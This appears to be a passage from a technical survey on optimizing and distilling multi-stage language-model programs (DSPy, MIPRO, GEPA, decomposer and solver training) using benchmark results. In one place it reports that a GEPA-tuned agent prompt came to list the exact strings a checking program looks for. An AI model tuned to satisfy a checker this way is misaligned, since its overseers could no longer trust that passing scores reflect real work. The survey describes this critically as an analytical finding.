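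The programs would also have been weak teachers. Their final answers were wrong 35% of the time for placebo descriptions, 30% for adherence and 31% for QASPER. A developer running them on thousands of new papers would have no gold answers for filtering out the errors. Placebo classification was accurate enough to train on, but a keyword search already does it almost as well.

### Effort, small test sets and simple trees

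Reppert and colleagues don't report how many hours each improvement took. For the gold answers alone, two contract workers answered each question, and an Ought employee usually had to change their answers substantially. In its 2022 plan for Elicit, Ought calls adding a new basic task "labor-intensive", since people have to choose the data, write gold answers, collect examples and check the results. Much of the work on the placebo program can't be reused because the program was specific to placebos. The selection method and worked examples for adherence also took effort, but they can be reused for other questions.

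The researchers may also have fitted their programs to the test questions. They report scores on held-out test sets, but the 14 misclassified trials and 64 wrong adherence answers in their error analyses exactly match the error counts implied by the baselines' test scores. They therefore seem to have studied errors on the test set, and if they did so before choosing their fixes, the final scores are too high. They also corrected gold answers when they noticed mistakes during evaluation, which is reasonable, but people are more likely to notice a mistake when it makes a good answer look wrong. The QASPER results are somewhat reassuring, because the version that did best on adherence also did best there.

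The workflow depends on gold answers, although Ought's main argument for supervising steps was about questions that have none. A developer could refine a program on questions with known answers and then use it on a question without one, such as the transit comparison, but none of the three case studies tests this.

Finally, Reppert and colleagues concede that decompositions in earlier work, and to some extent their own, are "fairly simple, even when they make hundreds of language model calls". For example, asking the same question of every paragraph takes many calls but little planning. They say their programs did better mostly by helping the model use a long text. The model could handle only 4,096 tokens, including its answer, so the single-prompt version often couldn't read the whole paper. Current models can, so that version's scores of 69% and 30% on placebos are weak evidence of how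 a single call would do today. In its question-and-answer session, Ought's team worried about overusing decomposition and noted that larger models might be the best solution to some of Elicit's problems.

Reppert and colleagues expected language models to eventually take over the diagnosis and editing. That would save human time, but a model that revises a program hundreds of times against the same 20 trials could overfit to them much faster than a person would.

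## Tuning multi-stage language model programs from a final score

Ought's researchers improved a program by reading its traces and rewriting the step that had failed. An optimizer can automate this by changing the prompts, running the program on questions with known answers, and keeping the changes that raise the score. Usually it can score only the final answer, because nobody has written down what the intermediate steps should have produced.

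### One score for many modules

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, state the problem for a program $\Phi$ with $m$ modules. Each module is a language model call with its own prompt, which has a slot for an instruction $s_i$ and slots for a set of examples $d_i$, showing inputs and good outputs for that module. The training set $D$ pairs each input $x$ with information $x'$ for checking the result, such as the right answer. A metric $\mu$ scores the final output, and the optimizer looks for

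$$\arg\max_{s_1,d_1,\dots,s_m,d_m}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mu\big(\Phi_{s,d}(x),\,x'\big).$$

The final score provides no gradient for tuning the program, because the modules pass text to each other and many developers reach the model through an interface that hides its weights. Trying every combination of instructions and examples is also impractical. With two modules, and ten instructions and ten sets of examples for each, there are 10,000 combinations, and testing them all on 500 questions would take 5 million runs.

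The hardest part is credit assignment, i.e. working out which module's prompt deserves the credit or blame for the final score. Take an invented program that answers questions in two steps. The first module writes a search query, and the second reads the pages found and answers. The current prompts are Q0 and A0. An alternative first prompt, Q1, asks for three queries instead of one, which finds the right page more often but also brings in irrelevant pages. An alternative second prompt, A1, explains how to ignore irrelevant pages. The program's accuracy is:

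| | A0 | A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q0 | 40% | 40% |
| Q1 | 38% | 60% |

An optimizer that tests one change at a time will keep the old prompts, because Q1 alone lowers the score slightly and A1 alone does nothing. It will therefore miss the 20-point gain from making both changes. In preliminary experiments, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that a one-at-a-time method worked no better than the alternatives and took much longer.

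### Examples from successful runs

DSPy, a framework from Omar Khattab and colleagues at Stanford for writing language model programs, makes up for the missing labels by bootstrapping. The optimizer runs the program on the training questions and records each module's inputs and outputs. If the final answer scores above a threshold, it treats every record from that run as a correct example for its module, and otherwise it discards the run. It then tries random selections of these examples in the prompts and keeps the one that scores best on validation questions.

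At 40% accuracy, the search program produces 200 successful runs from 500 questions. This gives 200 candidate examples for each module without anyone having to write example search queries by hand.

But a right answer doesn't prove that the query was good. Suppose the first module finds the right page in 40% of runs, and the second module then answers correctly 85% of the time. In the other 60% of runs, the second module still answers correctly 10% of the time because the model can answer without the page. The first group contributes 34 points of accuracy and the second contributes 6, so 30 of the 200 saved queries failed to find the page. If the questions had yes-or-no answers, so that a guess was right half the time, almost half of the saved queries would be failures.

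### MIPRO

MIPRO, the optimizer that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues developed, tunes instructions as well as examples. It has three parts:

- A language model proposes several instructions for each module. Its prompt includes a summary of the training data, a summary of the program, and some bootstrapped examples.
- The optimizer scores each combination on a small random batch of questions instead of the whole training set.
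- A surrogate model, which predicts how well a combination will do from the trials so far, chooses what to try next. MIPRO's surrogate divides past trials into a good group and the rest, and favors choices that are common in the good group and rare outside it.

In the search program, suppose the optimizer tries each of the four combinations on three batches of 25 questions, with these results:

| Combination | Right answers out of 25 |
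|---|---|
| Q0 and A0 | 10, 8, 12 |
| Q1 and A0 | 9, 11, 7 |
| Q0 and A1 | 11, 9, 10 |
| Q1 and A1 | 16, 13, 15 |

The score from a single batch is noisy, with a standard error of about 10 points at 40% accuracy. But the best three of the 12 trials all used Q1 and A1, while each of those prompts appeared in only three of the other nine, so the surrogate will favor the pair. The 12 trials took 300 runs, whereas testing all four combinations on 500 questions would have taken 2,000. MIPRO also periodically takes the combination with the best average batch score and tests it on the whole training set. At the end, it returns the combination that scored highest in these full tests.

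The method avoids the problem with tuning one prompt at a time because its trials vary both prompts at once. But the surrogate can only choose among instructions written at the start, so if none of them is good, the trials don't help to write better ones.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO in 2024 on seven programs with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, while GPT-3.5 proposed most of the instructions. Each optimizer had a budget equivalent to between 20 and 50 passes over the training set. The scores are averages over five runs, on test questions:

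| Task | Untuned | Bootstrapped examples, random search | MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with negation (ScoNe) | 69.1 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 36.1 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotPotQA with rules on answer format | 6.0 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer) | 25.3 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Classifying irises | 40.9 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Classifying irises, misspelled prompt | 32.0 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
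| Heart disease | 26.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

MIPRO did better than the baselines on five of the seven tasks, by up to 13 points. The 13-point lead was on the version of HotPotQA with format rules, which the researchers designed to test whether instructions matter when a few examples can't convey all the rules. On ordinary HotPotQA the lead over random search was 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. On most tasks the bootstrapped examples accounted for most of the improvement over the untuned program.

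### Reflecting on failed runs

MIPRO's surrogate works from scores alone, but a failed run contains much more information. A compiler error, for example, may state exactly what was wrong with a program that scored 0. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, made use of this text. Their optimizer keeps a pool of candidate programs, each with its own set of prompts, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool and one of its modules, taking the modules in rotation.
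2. Run the candidate on a small batch of training questions.
3. Show a language model the module's current prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, and ask it to explain what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the changed program on the same batch. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and test it on the validation set.

GEPA records which candidates do best on each validation question, removes those that others dominate, and picks among the rest in proportion to how many questions they lead on. A prompt that is mediocre overall therefore survives if it solves some questions that no other prompt solves. With Qwen3 8B on four tasks, this selection rule raised average accuracy by 12.4 points over the untuned program, compared with 6.1 points when the optimizer always picked the candidate with the best average.

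The resulting prompts contain lessons a person might have written. On HotPotQA, the prompt for the second search includes an instruction to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first page gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the next query should name the region.

GEPA still accepts changes one module at a time. In the search example, neither Q1 nor A1 would raise the score alone, so either could enter the pool only through a lucky batch. A language model that reads the traces may write a better Q1 that avoids irrelevant pages, but GEPA doesn't guarantee this.

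Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO, and with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, which here changed the model's weights using the program's final score. A rollout is one run of the program plus the scoring of its answer. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Method | HotPotQA | AIME 2025 (competition math) | Average of six tasks | Average rollouts per task |
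|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 42.3 | 27.3 | 45.2 | – |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 38.0 | 48.9 | 24,000 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 20.0 | 47.8 | – |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 32.0 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat reinforcement learning on every task except AIME with a sixth of the rollouts, and it used most of its rollouts to compare candidate prompts on validation questions. However, reinforcement learning had only 24,000 rollouts, while Agrawal and colleagues cite recent work that used hundreds of thousands. The comparison therefore shows that GEPA is better when rollouts are limited, but not that tuning prompts can achieve more than tuning weights.

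*ROMA* (2026) reports that GEPA+, its successor to GEPA, raised accuracy on HotPotQA from 62.0% to 65.0% and on a privacy task from 85.6% to 91.7%. On AIME, GEPA+ converged in 150 evaluations instead of 560, but accuracy rose only from 30.0% to 32.3%, a difference of less than one problem on the 30-problem test.

### What the optimizers learn

Some of the gains have little to do with reasoning. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 500 competition math problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt instructed the model to write only the boxed answer after its reasoning and to give exact values instead of decimals. This turned near misses into exact matches and cut the average output by a third. The change is useful to a developer who needs answers in that format, but it doesn't show that the model became better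 at math.

Other lessons are too specific to be useful elsewhere. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) followed GEPA through two phases of tuning the prompt of an agent that works on computer tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. It listed lessons for individual tasks by name, with exact file paths and even the strings that the checking program looks for in the output. A model trained on the outputs of such a program would learn to satisfy the checker along with whatever else the tuning had taught.

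It also isn't clear how much the added complexity of these optimizers helps. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) compared GEPA and MIPROv2 with a method that only shows a language model random examples, asks it for prompts, scores them on validation questions, and keeps the best one. The averages below cover the same six tasks as the GEPA study, but with GPT-4.1-mini. The untuned programs scored differently in Chen's setup, so these numbers aren't comparable with the Qwen ones above.

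| Method | Average accuracy | Average rollouts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 50.2 | – | $0.43 |
| MIPROv2 | 56.9 | 3,936 | $10.84 |
| GEPA | 61.1 | 3,936 | $11.34 |
| Generate and select | 61.1 | 1,761 | $7.70 |

The two methods tied overall, but their results differed by task. GEPA led by 6 points on HotPotQA, where reading the traces may help identify which search went wrong. Giving the simple method six times as many rollouts cut this lead to 1.3 points. The simple method led on instruction following and, once Chen had raised its budget to match GEPA's, on HoVer. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences mean little. Chen suggests, but didn't test, that strong models can already write good prompts, which would leave less for a complicated optimizer to add.

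In the same study, the selected prompts scored much higher in validation than on the test set. On AIME, the simple method tried 20 prompts on 15 validation problems each. The best prompt for GPT-4.1-mini got 80% of these right but only 48% of the test problems. Luck would explain much of that gap. If all 20 prompts had a true accuracy of 50%, the best of them would still score about 74% on 15 problems. On the instruction-following task, the score fell from 96.7% on 30 validation questions to 51.5% on the test set. Luck alone would explain only about 17 points of that drop, so the validation questions were probably also easier than the test questions. Anyone who tunes a program to generate training data needs a separate test set to know how good the data is.

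### Fine-tuning the modules

Bootstrapped runs can also provide training data for the model that the modules call. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, ran a program on its training questions and kept the node pairs from runs with correct final answers. They then pooled these pairs and fine-tuned the single model that all the modules shared, so it learned every module's task.

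Before training, the researchers replaced each tuned prompt in the examples with a plain one, so the model learned to do with a short prompt what it had done with a long one. This distilled the tuned prompts into the weights. The program still makes as many calls as before.

The method can alternate with prompt tuning, which here meant choosing bootstrapped examples by random search. The table shows accuracy on HotPotQA for a program with three modules and 1,000 training questions, averaged over three runs:

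| What the optimizer tuned | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.2 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Weights | 22.9 | 12.2 | 34.8 |
| Prompts | 33.8 | 33.3 | 46.9 |
| Prompts, then weights, then prompts | 37.6 | 34.8 | 46.7 |

Tuning the weights alone did little, probably because a weak program produces few correct runs to learn from. At 17% accuracy, 1,000 questions yield around 170 correct runs, and tuning the prompts first roughly doubles that. In seven of nine pairings of model and task, combining prompt and weight tuning gave the best result, but the best combination varied. Over all nine, tuning prompts, then weights, then prompts again averaged 51.8%, only a point better than tuning the prompts once.

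A second round of weight tuning could sharply reduce accuracy. On grade-school math, Llama 3 rose from 72.7% to 75.1% after one round, then fell to 44.1% after two. Soylu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it is consistent with how errors have accumulated in other self-training loops. The study used small models from 2023 and 2024 and tried only LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Larger models produce more correct runs, so fine-tuning may work better on them.

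### The price of passing messages

All of these methods take the program's structure as given. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy a program loses through its structure, or more precisely through what one stage fails to pass on to the next. They ran each program in two versions, or arms. In the strict arm, every stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output. In the full arm, it also sees the original problem. The model, the stages and their instructions are the same in both, and the tax is the difference:

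$$\text{tax} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{full}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{strict}}.$$

The study tested 21 open models on two math benchmarks, with 200 problems per test. On MATH-500, gemma-3-12B solved 55.5% of problems when every stage could see the problem, but only 15.0% with a strict four-stage program. This 40.5-point loss was the largest in the main set of tests. A newer model, gemma-4-12B, still lost 37 points.

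To check that the missing content was responsible, Bu and colleagues gave the stages a copy of the problem with nearly every word blanked out. This copy added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem but recovered nothing. Showing the stages half of the problem's words also recovered almost nothing.

Most of the loss happened where a stage had instructions to condense. The first stage of the four-stage program had to list the numerical quantities and the question, which leaves out how the quantities relate. Condensing stages cost 15.2 points on average, and stages that restated the problem cost 3.9. In a three-stage program with gemma-3-12B, the tax in points depended on two choices in a single stage's instruction:

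| What the stage keeps | Written as prose | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Starting from the top left, switching to a list lowers the score by 2.5 points and dropping the relationships lowers it by 7. Doing both lowers it by 32, over three times the sum, so an optimizer that estimated each effect separately would badly misjudge the combination. Starting from the bottom right, undoing either change recovers at least 25 points, so even a method that changes one thing at a time would find an improvement if it worked on the right stage.

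An optimizer working from the final score might well rewrite the wrong stage's prompt. The wrong answers appear in the later stages, but an optimizer can rewrite the last prompt indefinitely without recovering a relationship that the first stage left out. MIPRO and GEPA could both rewrite the first stage's instruction to keep the relationships. They can't give a later stage access to the original problem, because they change prompts, not the flow of information between modules.

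If only one stage can see the problem again, it should be the stage after the loss. On MATH-500, gemma-3-12B regained 23.5 points this way, almost all that it could regain. Showing the problem to the stage before the loss lowered its score by 2.5 points, and did worse than no repair for all seven models tested. Bu and colleagues also tried to predict from the type of instructions which stage would benefit from seeing the problem, but their rule failed a preregistered test. They therefore recommend measuring each stage separately, by showing it the problem while the others stay strict.

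The 40 points may not be typical. These problems fit easily into one call, and a single call to gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of them, far more than either version of the program. Both benchmarks are mathematical, and the performance loss was smaller on the one other task the researchers could measure cleanly. When the input is a book or a pile of documents, later stages often can't be given all of it, so the only remedy may be better messages from earlier stages.

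Tuning one module at a time against the whole system's score also has erratic effects in larger systems. In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) adapted GEPA to multi-agent systems and tuned each agent's prompt in turn, using the final score and that agent's own traces. Results ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16. Tuning improved the average on seven of nine tasks, but it became harder with more agents. It worked better when the agents had to communicate in a fixed structure and when each agent's own work was easy to check. The benefit of a fixed structure fits the interface results, since it limits how much a new prompt for one agent can disrupt the next agent's input.

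### Rewarding a stage for what follows

Another way to improve a fixed program is to sample several outputs at each stage and pass on the best one. The difficulty is again that an output can look good and still be of no use to the next stage. Fan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *PARM*, trained reward models to make this choice for a program that solves optimization problems, such as scheduling. The first stage turns the description into a mathematical formulation, and the second writes code from that formulation. A formulation $F_i$ counts as good if at least one of the programs $S_{ij}$ written from it gives the right result:

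$$R(F_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } S_{ij} \text{ passes the check,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A program counts as good if it passes. The trainer pairs good outputs with bad ones and trains one reward model per stage to score the good output in each pair higher. The models that write the formulations and the code don't change. At run time, each stage produces 32 candidates and its reward model picks one.

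On NL4Opt, a set of 100 problems, solving accuracy rose from 39% with one candidate per stage to 50% with the trained reward models. The same reward model without this training reached 44%, so the training accounts for about half of the gain. Of the other three sets, the training raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points on two and lowered it by 5 points on one, a difference of a single problem in a set of 19. In a variant for grade-school math, where the first stage writes a plan, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 96.3%. The reward model for plans helped more than the one for code.

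The labels have the same weakness as the "hard" labels from rollouts in *Math-Shepherd*, where one success is enough for a good label. For the math variant, the trainer sampled ten programs per plan. If a flawed plan leads to a right answer 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten succeeds and the plan is labeled good. Labeling each plan by the share of its programs that pass would separate such plans from sound ones without any more runs, since the trainer has already run the programs.

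### When a good score hides a bad module

A run with a bad step can still end in a right answer, because the last module may produce the answer without relying on that step, reach it by chance, or correct the mistake. The bad step does little harm if the developer only wants question-answer pairs, but it is a serious problem if the developer trains on every module's records or wants a program whose steps people can check.

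Making a program more accurate can make this problem worse. When the stages could see the original question, gemma-4-12B solved 82.0% of MATH-500 at the end of the four-stage program, close to the 86.5% it reached in a single call. The last stages may have used the earlier stages' work or simply solved the question again, and we can't tell which from the score. Reppert and colleagues could tell which component had failed in Ought's program because the second call saw only what the first had passed on. That inference doesn't work when later stages can also see the original question.

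One can test whether the last stage uses the earlier modules' outputs by giving it the intermediate output from a different question, with everything else unchanged. If accuracy barely falls, the earlier modules contribute little, and their records are poor training data even if the final score is high. If accuracy falls sharply, the last stage does rely on them, but someone still needs to check a sample of intermediate outputs by hand for errors that the last stage corrects.

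## Training separate models to decompose and to solve

Soylu and colleagues fine-tuned a single model on the records of every module in a program. A developer can also train one model to write the subquestions and another to answer them. If one of these tasks is easier, a small model could do it while a large model does the other.

Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022), in *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, trained a problem decomposer and a subproblem solver on the step-by-step reasoning of a larger model. They report that this raised the performance of small models by over 70% compared with baselines on three sets of reasoning questions, and that in some cases GPT-2 large beat a model ten times its size. But both the decomposer and the solver were small, so the main result doesn't show which of the two jobs is easier for a small model.

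### Two datasets from the same traces

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, tested decomposing and solving separately. Their teacher was GPT-3.5 and their main student was Vicuna-13B, an open model. They repeated one test with the smaller Mistral-7B. The teacher wrote up to three subquestions at once, then answered them in order, followed by the original question.

One of the math problems is about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and asks how many bolts it takes in total. Each such problem gives two training records:

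- The decomposer's record pairs the question with the teacher's subquestions, such as how much white fiber the robe needs.
- The solver's record pairs the question and its subquestions with the teacher's subanswers (2 and 1) and final answer (3).

The subquestions are therefore the target in one dataset and part of the input in the other.

If the correct answer is known, the trainer can filter the decomposer's data as DSPy's bootstrapping does, keeping only subquestions that led the teacher to the right final answer. This can also discard good subquestions, as it would have if the teacher had made an addition mistake and answered 4 for the robe. For the solver, Wu and colleagues tried replacing the teacher's final answer with the correct one instead of filtering.

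In *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models*, Tarasov and Shridhar (2024) had ChatGPT split and answer each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K three times. It got 68% of the attempts right, so screening out the wrong ones would discard about a third of the data. The problems it never solved averaged 269 characters, compared with 217 for those it solved every time. Screening would therefore leave fewer long problems for training the student, and those are probably the ones that most need splitting.

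They also asked ChatGPT to judge whether each subquestion was useful, as a cheap form of process supervision. It judged each subquestion three times and marked about 90% of them as useful all three times. Sets of subquestions with at least one negative verdict still led to a right answer 62% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. The verdicts accounted for about 70% of the dataset's $100 cost.

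### Distilling the decomposer, then the solver

Wu and colleagues used three datasets. GSM8K contains the grade-school math problems from earlier sections. DROP contains questions about a passage of text, and its F1 score measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference. Bamboogle has 125 questions that each combine two facts, such as when the longest bridge in the world opened.

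| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3.5 | 20.3 | 46.5 | 49.6 |
| None | Vicuna | 9.4 | 26.7 | 33.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Distilled Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| Distilled Vicuna, screened data | GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Distilled Vicuna | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
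| GPT-3.5 | Distilled Vicuna, correct final answers | 51.6 | 20.3 | 40.8 |

GPT-3.5 solved problems about as well with the distilled decomposer's decompositions as with its own. The distilled decomposer's 1.9-point lead on GSM8K is about the size of the sampling error on a test of 1,319 problems. The distilled solver did much worse than GPT-3.5 on every benchmark, and on DROP it did worse than Vicuna without extra training. Wu and colleagues conclude that decomposing is easier to distill than solving.

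The table also shows that on GSM8K the decomposer had less to gain from distillation than the solver. Replacing GPT-3.5 with an ordinary Vicuna lowers the score by only 2.2 points when Vicuna is the decomposer, but by 37 when it is the solver. Distillation raised Vicuna's score by 4 points as a decomposer and by 21 as a solver. The student decomposer matched its teacher mainly because it started out nearly as good. DROP is better evidence for the paper's conclusion, since distilling the decomposer closed nearly all of an 8.6-point gap.

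The first row probably overstates the benefit of decomposition. GPT-3.5's 20.3% on GSM8K comes from a single-stage prompt that doesn't ask for written steps, whereas the two-stage version lets the model write out its subanswers. Wu and colleagues didn't include a chain-of-thought baseline, which would have shown how much of the 45-point gain came from splitting the question and how much from writing out intermediate steps.

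The savings are modest because solving costs more than decomposing. By the paper's estimates, GPT-3.5 costs $0.13 to decompose the GSM8K test questions and $0.63 to solve them. Distilling the decomposer cuts the cost of decomposing to $0.01, which reduces the total by 17%. On DROP, where decomposing costs $0.73 and solving $0.96, it saves 40%. Distilling the solver would save 71% on GSM8K and 53% on DROP, but with the loss of accuracy shown above. These figures are approximate because Wu and colleagues derived the cost of Vicuna from GPT-3.5's price and a rough guess at its size.

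### Transfer to other data and other solvers

A decomposer is more useful if it also works on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. Wu and colleagues trained students on GSM8K and tested them on DROP, and vice versa, using the versions whose training had made use of the correct answers. The decomposer trained on GSM8K scored 51.1 on DROP, compared with the teacher's 55.7. The one trained on DROP scored 63.2 on GSM8K, compared with the teacher's 65.1. The solvers' scores fell to 8.0 on DROP and 11.3 on GSM8K.

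Most of the decomposer's apparent transfer, which Wu and colleagues describe as strong, is ability that the ordinary Vicuna already had. As a decomposer, the ordinary Vicuna scored 47.1 on DROP and 62.9 on GSM8K. Training it on math closed less than half of its gap to the teacher on DROP, and training it on DROP added 0.3 points on GSM8K. The solvers' results are more striking, because solvers trained on one dataset scored far below the ordinary Vicuna on the other.

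The distilled decomposer also worked with solvers other than its teacher. With GPT-4 answering a sample of the GSM8K questions, accuracy was 91.5% with the distilled decomposer, 90.5% with GPT-3.5's decompositions and 88.5% with the ordinary Vicuna's. A strong solver apparently doesn't depend much on which model wrote the subquestions. GPT-3.5, the middle solver, gained the most from a better decomposer, although Wu and colleagues say that weaker solvers gain more. On GSM8K, replacing the ordinary decomposer with the distilled one added 2 points with Vicuna as solver, 9.5 with GPT-3.5 and 3 with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 also gained the most on DROP. Vicuna may have gained less because a weak solver can get even good subquestions wrong.

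The researchers tested Mistral-7B only on Bamboogle, where the pattern was similar but the differences were smaller. As a decomposer for GPT-3.5, it scored 56.8 before training, 55.2 after distillation and 60.0 with screening. The gain from screening over the untrained model is four more correct answers out of 125.

### Does solving need more knowledge?

Wu and colleagues explain their results by saying that a solver has to know more facts than fit into a small model, while a decomposer only needs general strategies. For example, a model only has to understand the sentence "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" to split it into two questions about age, but it has to know the players' ages to answer them.

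This explanation is plausible for Bamboogle but weak for DROP, where the passage given to the solver usually contains the answer. An experiment in the paper's appendix points to another cause. The distilled solver had learned to write its subanswers before its final answer, and it sometimes gave the answer to a subquestion as the final one. When the researchers removed the subanswers from the training targets, its score on DROP rose from 13.4 to 53.2, close to the 55.7 of its teacher, GPT-3.5. When the targets used correct final answers, the same change raised the score from 20.3 to 72.6, well above the teacher's. Vicuna evidently had the capacity for the task, and the form of its training data limited its score.

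On GSM8K, removing the written subanswers cut the solver's accuracy from 49.0% to 5.5%, since it had to produce the result of several calculations at once. The failures there don't seem to come from missing facts either. In the paper's example, a distilled solver correctly works out that the robe needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and 1 of white. The third subquestion then asks for the white fiber again in different words, which leads the solver to a wrong final answer of 12.

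Decomposition was also unnecessary on DROP. A Vicuna trained to give the correct answer without subquestions scored 72.3, almost the same as with GPT-3.5's subquestions. The main text reports that fine-tuning a one-stage student on the correct answers gave worse results than the pipeline, but this is true only on GSM8K.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's explanation. A 13-billion-parameter model copied GPT-3.5's subquestions well but copied its multi-step calculations badly. The difference comes from knowledge, calculation or the layout of the targets, depending on the dataset.

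Not every student learns to decompose well, though. Tarasov and Shridhar trained much smaller models on ChatGPT's subquestions for GSM8K, then had ChatGPT answer the subquestions these students wrote. ChatGPT's accuracy was 68.2% with its own subquestions, 57.6% with those of GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) and 49.3% with those of DistilGPT, the smallest student. These scores include screening, which added 2 to 4 points when ChatGPT was the solver. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of scored examples, did no better on average than plain imitation, whether or not the rewards included ChatGPT's judgments of individual subquestions.

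### Training a decomposer against a fixed solver

A decomposer that learns by copying a teacher's subquestions isn't adapted to the model that will answer them. Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, instead trained a decomposer on its solver's answers. The solver was text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that they couldn't modify, and the decomposer was LLaMA 13B. The solver first attempts the question. The decomposer reads the question and this attempt, then writes subquestions. The solver answers them in turn, then tries the original question again using its first attempt, the subquestions and their answers.

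The decomposer first learned by imitation from 7,000 problems, with subquestions that text-davinci-003 had written from the reference solutions. Then came reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which works as follows:

1. The decomposer writes subquestions for a training problem, one token at a time.
2. The solver answers, and a program computes a reward.
3. A value function $V$, a small addition to the decomposer, predicts at each point in the text $s_t$ how much reward is still to come. Comparing its predictions with the actual rewards $r$ gives the advantage of each token:

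$$\hat G_t = \sum_{i \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^i \big[\, r_{t+i} + \gamma V(s_{t+i+1}) - V(s_{t+i}) \,\big].$$

4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The bracket measures how much better things went at one token than $V$ had predicted, and the constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the weight of later tokens. The training objective is

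$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\hat G_t\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\phi)\big],$$

where $\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the decomposer gives to token $a_t$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the decomposer as it was after the imitation stage. The last term penalizes drift, as in OpenAI's book project. Nothing here requires access to the solver's weights.

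The reward is the sum of five parts, each with an example from the paper:

| Part | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the question's nouns and numbers that appear in the subquestions | 5 of 9, or 0.55 |
| Consistency | For each subquestion, 1 point if the solver's answer is about the thing asked, plus the similarity between question and answer | 1.70 for one subquestion |
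| Order of operations | Share of the reference solution's operations that the solver's final reasoning matches in order | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |
| Closeness to the reference | For each step, a bonus if it is closer to the reference than the solver's first attempt was, otherwise a penalty | 0.46 over five steps |
| Correctness | 1 point if the final answer is right | 0 for a wrong answer |

Only the last part depends on getting the problem right, and it carries little weight. The consistency part adds up over subquestions, so one more subquestion with an on-topic answer can earn more than a correct final answer. In the paper's example, one good worker paints a house in 12 hours, and the subquestion is how many good workers could paint it in 3 hours. The solver answers 3 instead of the correct 4, but the decomposer still receives 1.70 points.

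The method still improved results. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, text-davinci-003 scored 41.6% with a chain of thought, 45.4% when it wrote the subquestions itself, and 54.5% with the trained decomposer. A version of the decomposer that didn't read the solver's first attempt reached 53.2%, so this feedback added little on AQuA, but it raised accuracy on number theory problems from 18.4% to 26.1%. These comparisons don't make clear how much the reinforcement learning added to the imitation stage.

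The decomposer also raised the scores of LLaMA 13B as a solver, and Juneja and colleagues take this as evidence that the decomposer works with any solver. LLaMA 13B went from 17.7% to 22.0% on AQuA, where guessing would score 20% because each question has five options.

Rewarding the decomposer for the solver's success also encourages it to do part of the solving. In one of the paper's imitation examples, 3 of 15 boots belong to Jake, and a subquestion asks about choosing "one of the 12 boots not owned by Jake", which already includes the subtraction. Putting part of the solution into the questions can help a weak solver, so the pair may score better, but the subanswers no longer provide an independent check on the decomposer's reasoning.

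### Subgoals that the solver can use

The clearest comparison between copying subgoals and training against a solver comes from programming by example, where a system must write a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) uses a decomposer that predicts the result of the next step and a solver that writes the code for that step.

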